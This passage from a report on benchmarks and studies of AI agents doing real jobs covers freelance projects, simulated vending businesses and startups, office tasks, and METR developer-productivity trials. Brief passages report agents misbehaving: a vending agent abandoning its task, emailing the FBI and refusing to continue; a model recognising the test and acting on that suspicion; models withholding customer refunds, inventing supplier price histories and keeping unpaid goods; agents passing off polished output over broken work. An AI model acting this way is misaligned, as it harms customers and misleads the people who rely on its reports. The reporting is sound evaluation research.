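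GDPval treats appearance as part of the job. It presents as an advantage that its expert graders consider structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and the graders had to justify their choices in detail. This is reasonable for slides that a client will show to investors, but it leaves open how often graders missed errors in well-presented work. Researchers could measure this by planting mistakes in such work and counting how many the graders catch.

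For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists and found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They had evaluators make an overall judgment instead and trained them to look for common faults in AI work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was misshapen and had no surface textures, which people could see only if they opened the model.

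AI judges have particular trouble evaluating this work. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The researchers believe it failed because judging such work requires the same skill with professional software that agents lack when producing it.

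Human evaluators may find the job harder as AI work improves, and Mazeika and colleagues expect to need more experienced evaluators and more time per project. In 2025 the faults were usually obvious, so evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, with a guideline of 20 minutes at most. The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every project that had passed and found no wrongly failed work in a random sample of 50. But a sample that small cannot rule out that evaluators wrongly failed up to 5.8% of the work, which is more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

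Agents' Last Exam avoids much of this problem because it grades work with a script, so a neat table does not raise the score. In one task, Opus 4.7 had to decide which of two readers had marked a lung abnormality correctly on each of nine chest X-rays. It submitted all the required files with an entry for every case, but it had examined only a few of the images in detail. The script compared its entries with the hidden answers and gave it a third of the marks. This method requires every task to have a result that a computer can check. Sun and colleagues would accept an instruction to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. They would reject an instruction to design a new role-playing game with monsters, although a freelancer's client is more likely to want that.

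## Simulated jobs that run for weeks or months

In simulated jobs, unlike commissioned projects, an agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. A shop manager who buys too much stock in March has less cash in April, and a consultant who misses a deadline may lose the client.

An agent can fail such a job by forgetting something it knew, such as which supplier cheats. It can also plan badly and commit to more than its staff or money allows. Or it can fail to check an assumption, for example that a delivery has arrived.

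### Early breakdowns at a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2, and none of these steps was hard on its own. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula determined what customers bought. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

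Every model had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, but its worst run ended with $476. One person who did the job for five hours without preparation finished with $844.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived and got an error. It concluded that the business was failing and announced its closure. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime and then refused to continue.

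Most breakdowns began on the morning of the expected delivery date given in the supplier's email. The agent acted as if the goods had already arrived, although they could come later in the day. Looking at the inventory again would have solved the problem, so these were mainly failures to check.

The evidence on memory is less clear. The scaffold kept only the latest 30,000 tokens of the record. For seven of nine models, sales stopped, on average, after old messages had begun to drop out, which would be consistent with forgetting. But the delay between the two varied widely, and GPT-4o mini did worse when the scaffold kept more of the record.

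### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) tested twelve models on a longer and less forgiving job. The agent spends a simulated year running a startup with eight employees and $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays monthly wages. Repeated work for the same client builds trust, which can halve the work that later contracts require.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows at least threefold and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent has to identify these clients from its own failures. The scaffold also deletes all but the last 20 turns of the conversation, so the agent has to write anything worth remembering in a notebook.

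Each model had three runs. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently ended above $200,000. Opus averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about a tenth of Opus's computing cost. Seven models lost money on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Even Opus's results varied a lot. It made $750,000 in its weakest run, so its other two must have averaged about $1.53 million.

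Many agents never recorded what they needed to remember. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent listed no clients to avoid in its notebook. The three best models noticed that the work had grown after they accepted a contract, and wrote rules against taking more work from that client. He et al. call notebook use the strongest predictor of success. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notebook more often than GLM-5 did and still went bankrupt in two of three runs.

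Sonnet's main problem was taking on too much work at once. On turn 7 of one run it wrote itself a rule to do one contract at a time, and on turn 8 it accepted four without inspecting them. It averaged 7.2 active contracts across its runs, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for the three best models. Employees assigned to several contracts split their time, which slows every contract. Of Sonnet's 17 failed contracts in that run, 41% would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. The test's instructions contributed to the problem because they told agents to run several contracts at once when possible, although they also explained how this slows the work.

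Other agents, such as Gemini 3 Flash, rarely inspected a contract before accepting it. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn. It accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but it completed enough work for honest clients to average $394,000.

Grok 4.20 had a problem that none of these categories covers. It correctly wrote in its notes that it had one month of money left, and it named a client to avoid. It then accepted work from a different client whose contracts had always failed, and left one contract untouched for 81 days until Grok went bankrupt. Even Opus, which inspected every contract, once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

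### Newer models and larger businesses

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has since replaced it with a harder version that simulates a year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the average bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard in September 2026 with $15,515 (± $1,074), ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094).

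Newer models usually earn more. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). But Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. That difference is smaller than the spread in Opus 5's results, so it may be due to chance.

Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Epoch's index of general capability, came only 12th in November. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. If it ordered cautiously because it suspected a test, its score understates how well it would run a business it believed was real.

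Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The estimate is a calculation (about $206 a day for 302 days), not the result of a person running the machine.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) expanded the job to 20 machines that share a warehouse. The agent has 180 days and 40,000 yuan. Deliveries take about three days, stock expires, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that uses standard inventory formulas. It sets stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, refills the machines weekly and adjusts prices by trial.

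| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 34,090 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | Not applicable (one run) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 16,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 27,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 11,330 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 41,750 |

All 15 runs by AI agents made money, a clear change from the early collapses, although the businesses are too different for a direct comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. Sonnet 5.5 was consistent but earned little, partly because its machines stood empty on a quarter of days.

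The remaining mistakes look more like a manager's carelessness than a breakdown. One Kimi K3 agent saw 4,701 items in the warehouse and requested 49 transfers without checking which products the items were, and the simulation rejected every transfer. In another run, a Kimi K3 agent ordered 80 more units of a product it was not selling, although it already had 2,158 in storage. A GLM agent requested four impossible transfers, corrected them, and requested the same four again five days later. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each mistake is.

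The agents also showed little sign of learning on the job. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. Changes in the weather, holidays and stock could explain some of the slowdown.

### An office where files change overnight

Running a shop involves many similar decisions. Office work is more varied, and colleagues can change a file without anyone noticing. *ClawMark* (2026) describes 100 tasks in fields such as insurance, law and human resources, each lasting two to six simulated working days. Between days, new emails arrive, appointments move and figures in spreadsheets change. The agent's morning message mentions only some of these changes.

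In one task, the agent handles a ¥1.2 million insurance claim after a fire. A table of rates changes without notice during the week, and the agent must wait for the fire department's final report before approving or rejecting the claim. Scripts check the emails, files and records after each day.

Seven models took the test in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 75.8 out of 100, but fully completed only 14% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed the most, at 20%. Each model attempted the tasks only once, so it is unknown how much the scores vary between runs, and the ranking of the top models may be due to chance.

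On three-day tasks, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day, when the first changes appear. Opus fell from 80.6 to 69.0. The researchers did not run a version without changes, so the second day's work may simply be harder. The individual checks are stronger evidence, because models failed 56.5% of those that tested whether they had noticed an unannounced change, compared with 31.6% of all checks. An agent could have avoided many of these failures by reopening the file.

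Models also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered their results in the right system. For example, an agent may decide a claim correctly but never update the record its colleagues rely on. It is harder to tell how often agents forgot something or planned badly, because two thirds of all failures were on checks specific to a single task.

### Whether one assignment helps with the next

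*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) attempts to test whether AI agents get better at a job with experience, as new employees usually do. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer works out which fixes to a processor design affect her company's chips. She then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, review its security and write a notice for customers. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them to unlock the next assignment.

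Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of 17 combinations of model and scaffold, passing 42.2% of assignments with one submission each. When it could revise failed work once after feedback, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of tasks. The median combination passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%.

With feedback, Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments and then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later ones it reached. Multiplied together, these rates give the 23.3%, so the steep drop does not mean that agents get worse as they go. The rates are not evidence that Opus 5 learned either, because an agent reaches the later assignments mostly in tasks that suit it.

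The agents could keep notes and reusable procedures from one task to the next, but the models stayed the same. To find out how much the notes and procedures help, researchers would have to erase them before each task and compare the results with those of agents that kept them. The exam's designers describe this experiment but do not report running it. Their results show how far agents get through linked assignments but do not measure how much experience helps.

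A second chance with feedback that named only the general category of a fault raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and completed 23 full tasks instead of 8, which suggests that it could fix many faults its own checking had missed. But each combination of model and scaffold did only one full run with feedback and one without. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw scaffold did slightly worse with feedback (10.0% against 11.3%), which suggests that random variation affects the smaller differences.

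For most models, the scaffold mattered more than feedback. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in a scaffold called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better handling of notes may partly explain the difference, but the scaffolds differ in other ways too.

### How closely the simulations resemble work

Simulated customers react only in the ways their designers chose. AutoVend has one of the better models of demand, because its designers used sales records from 99 real machines. When they tested it on later weeks, its prediction of total sales was within 0.7% of the real figure. But they had to assume how customers respond to prices, and setting prices is among the agent's most important decisions. In YC-Bench, a dishonest client's demands grow, and the agent can't negotiate or point to the contract.

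A simulation may also reward conduct that would hurt a real business. In a version of Vending-Bench where models compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real seller that did this could lose customers or its payment provider. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so withholding refunds was not necessary to win. Deception is common too. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining with suppliers and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A high balance can therefore partly reflect dishonesty that the simulation does not penalize.

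With three to six runs per model, these tests can easily miss rare disasters. An agent that goes bankrupt one time in three would get through three runs without going bankrupt about 30% of the time. The tests also provide little evidence of how agents compare with people. The original Vending-Bench had one human participant, while YC-Bench and AutoVend compare agents with simple programs. An AI manager should at least beat such a program, but a skilled person might do much better.

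Andon Labs has begun replacing the simulated customers with real ones. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists one that printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

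Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence of how the models would do over a year. The ranking is not very informative either, because an agent that spent nothing would have beaten GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

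## Controlled studies of real software work

Software is a favourable field for AI agents because a computer can check much of the work. METR has tested AI on real programming work in two ways. In its randomised trials, people correct the AI's mistakes before handing anything over, so the AI's weaknesses show up as lost time. Its other studies have reviewers judge code that an agent wrote alone, and there the weaknesses show up as rejected work.

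### The slowdown of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

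Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can inflate those counts without more work getting done. In this study, the developers defined each task before the coin toss and recorded how long it took, including time spent on any corrections that reviewers asked for.

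Tasks took 19% longer with AI, after the researchers adjusted for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The raw difference was 34%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they were not simply bad at judging time. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers can't compare the two times directly. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster even when it takes longer.

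Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and they complained that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative, because the trial was too small to test each one.

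Inexperience with the tools is a less likely explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of using it.

The result applies to a demanding setting. Two earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks found that AI reduced the time needed by 21% and 56%. In the second, developers built a very basic web server, a self-contained job that resembles a lot of code in models' training data. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also asked developers in their trial to split any task longer than two hours, so the trial does not show how AI affects a project that takes a month.

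### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
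|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the real saving was larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The first trial paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower pay also discouraged some people from taking part.

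Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If a developer had one such task and eight others that take 2 hours either way, AI would halve the total from 36 hours to 18. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would show no effect from AI.

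This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI speeds up, although in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it helped on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, provides some evidence that they can. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks would therefore probably have raised the average, but nobody measured them, so the size of the increase is unknown.

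The study had other problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

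Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates, which can differ from measured speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. March 2025 was in the middle of the trial that found a slowdown. The trial measured speed rather than value, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but they are a reason for caution about the 2026 figure. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

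### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent working alone, in a basic scaffold, on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code had to pass tests that the original developers had written and that the agent could not see.

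The AI system passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions, each for a different task, and judged none ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which such projects require so that developers notice if later changes break the code. Three of the four had poor documentation, three broke rules on formatting or similar matters, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed.

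The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes to make one of those four solutions usable and 42 minutes for an average one of the 15. If so, starting from the agent's code would leave only about half the work, which is hard to reconcile with a 19% slowdown. The guesses may be too low, or developers in the trial may have spent the saved time prompting, waiting and checking.

These reviewers did not maintain the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. METR fixed both weaknesses in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest of which was Claude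 Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which solutions came from an AI.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so even good work has a substantial chance of rejection. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Across all the problems, including those where the AI failed the tests, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. When METR counted any solution that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so small objections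 do not explain the difference.

Some rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. METR estimates Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these problems at about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions, although both figures are rough because few of the problems are long.

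Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompts could solve many of the problems. However, one instruction favored the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which was the one fault that all four test-passing solutions had in the 2025 review.

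Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions, as OpenAI points out, but this seems to have been rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed AI solutions to 27 problems where the solutions had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the problems, though METR had not chosen the sample at random.

It is unclear whether the gap between the models' test scores and their scores with maintainers is growing or shrinking. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster, but the difference falls to 4 points, well within the margin of error, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

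### Evidence from 2026 models

AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and probably speeds them up now, but no trial gives a reliable estimate of how much. The best recent evidence comes from a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). The pilot avoids much of the problem with the second trial because participants all had AI and worked on the same task, so they could not hold back the tasks they most wanted AI for.

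METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

The pilot had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helped. If Opus 4.6 did not slow people down, Fable 5 made them at least 1.8 times as fast on this task. The task also suits AI, because anyone can time the script and see immediately whether a change helped.

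Firms whose developers write more code may not deliver more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare those that adopted AI coding agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Adopting agents increased the lines of code developers added by 30% and the number of changes they submitted for review by 23%. But the number of work items firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

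Code review was the bottleneck after firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton did not assign agents to firms at random, so their result depends on the assumption that early adopters would otherwise have changed in much the same way as the other firms. The result fits METR's findings that much AI-written code needs further work even when it passes its tests.

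It also suggests that the quality problem lasted into early 2026, after the release of every model that METR's maintainers had judged. The data end before Fable 5, and newer models may write code that needs less correction. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a finished solution when both can respond to reviewers. Such a study would count the time people spend reviewing and give agents the chance to revise their work that human developers normally get.

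## Records of real work given to AI inside research organisations

Research organisations that use agents every day can review what their staff asked agents to do and how it turned out, without running an experiment. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026, and Google released some with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff normally do. In all three organisations, AI did much worse than expected from its benchmark time horizons, yet OpenAI's researchers keep giving agents more work.

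### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, draws on sessions in which members of the company's research organisation, including managers and infrastructure builders as well as scientists, used coding agents. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. At publication, OpenAI did not explain who or what had estimated the human times.

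This method can cover far more tasks than people could grade, but leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours work with a clear result, such as a script that either runs or crashes. An AI judge may also be too lenient. The one the Center for AI Safety built to grade freelance projects passed more than twice as many as human evaluators did.

In November OpenAI published a second report under the same title, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

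| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied widely by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a model learns), but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

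Serving software may be hard for agents because new code has to work with a large existing system and run fast under heavy use. Monitoring may look easier than it is, because if most training runs go well, an agent will often be right just by reporting no problem. This contrast does not fit a simple rule that agents do well wherever a computer can check the result, since a computer can test code.

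### Changes in what people delegate

Researchers chose which tasks to give the models, so the rise between March and October does not show how much the models improved. OpenAI cautioned that these choices may have changed, according to EconoTimes.

Researchers may have learned what agents are good at. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs. Suppose that monitoring made up a tenth of all tasks, and that agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the rest, for an overall success rate of about 30%. If monitoring then grew to three tenths of tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 41% without any improvement in the agents.

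People also delegate harder work as models improve, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 50%. A better agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, but researchers trust it more, and four fifths of the tasks they give it are hard. The overall rate falls to 46%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task.

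Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could measure the models' improvement directly by giving the March and October agents the same set of past tasks.

The success rates also leave out the work researchers kept for themselves. High-level planning, for example, made up only a minimal share of the text agents produced. An agent that completes half of the tasks people choose to give it may be able to do much less than half of a researcher's job.

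### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI chose tasks to represent its staff's work, whether or not anyone would normally delegate them. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Each task had a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. But Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

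The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. They generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The limit would be easy to fix, but a reader unaware of it could draw a false conclusion from the whole experiment. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

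Epoch removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Because Epoch, like the Remote Labor Index, left out work that AI can already do, its results do not show what share of the organisation's work AI can handle.

Eleven tasks are also too few to rule out occasional success. A model that met Epoch's standard on 10% of tasks would still fail all 11 about 31% of the time, and one that met it on 20% would fail them all about 9% of the time. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard in the November round either.

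Epoch's results and OpenAI's 46% are compatible. OpenAI's researchers mostly give agents tasks they expect to be worth trying, and a result can be useful inside a project without being ready to publish. Epoch included graphics and articles for outside readers, and judged them by the standard it sets for its own staff.

### The gap between internal records and benchmark horizons

METR's formula allows a comparison of OpenAI's figures with benchmark results. The table below uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The last column shows the formula's prediction for a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, roughly what the best models reached on METR's tasks by November. This prediction assumes that success falls with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5.

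| Time a person would need | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 2025 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 32% | 83% |

OpenAI's agents succeeded on delegated work about as often as GPT-5, released 14 months earlier, would be expected to on METR's tasks of the same length. They succeeded far less often than the formula predicts for the best models of late 2026.

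Naam argues that this gap undermines forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Forecasters extend the benchmark trend and conclude that AI will soon complete projects that take people years. If AI can do much less at real work than on benchmarks, these forecasts start from an overestimate of what AI can do now.

Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons of the models behind each company's data are 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The gaps grow to 133-fold and 177-fold when he uses the best model available on 1 September, whose benchmark horizon he puts at 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by those gaps gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

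Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives a similar 80% horizon, about 16 minutes, and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. Both are rough because they rest on two wide ranges of task length. The 80% horizon is less certain because it is far shorter than any task in either range.

Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon had grown by only about a third. METR's horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, so progress inside OpenAI looks somewhat slower than METR's trend at 50% success and much slower at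 80%.

#### Objections to Naam's comparison

Critics have questioned Naam's use of Epoch's capability index to estimate METR horizons, because the index combines many benchmarks and can hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering. METR's tasks come largely from software, so the overall score probably makes Astra's horizon look too long and Fable's too short. A few points can change the estimated horizon a lot, because horizons have grown exponentially while the index has risen by a few points at a time.

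However, the conversion is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Even without Epoch's index, the 40-hour horizon from METR's own tests is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's records.

Some tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the cause of an error that no longer occurs, or to speed up a program that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. Most of METR's tasks, by contrast, have been completed by at least one person. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed about 58% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the longer ones. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would then rise from 16 minutes to about 44, cutting a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on the full set, however short the tasks.

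How to count impossible tasks depends on what is being measured. They are of little use for judging an agent's ability to do research, but an employer has to deal with them. A good employee would find out that the request could not work and explain why, while an agent might spend hours on it and then report success.

Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare each company's records with the best model from any company. It could explain much less of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's records with estimates for matching models. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

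Anthropic's published figures measure the share of work that Claude leads, rather than how often it succeeds. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude could lead 26% of the work with either a high or a low success rate on the tasks that staff delegate, so the figure does not show whether it does better than OpenAI's agents.

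The estimates of human time may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, and it found that insiders can be 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at two hours might count as ten or more on METR's scale. Applying METR's ratio would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two-fold and seven-fold. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for OpenAI's work, but this could be the largest single correction.

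Even random errors in the time estimates would exaggerate the gap. They would put some short tasks among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones, so success would appear to fall more slowly with length than it does. This flatter curve would reach 80% success only at a shorter task length, which would shorten the estimated 80% horizon.

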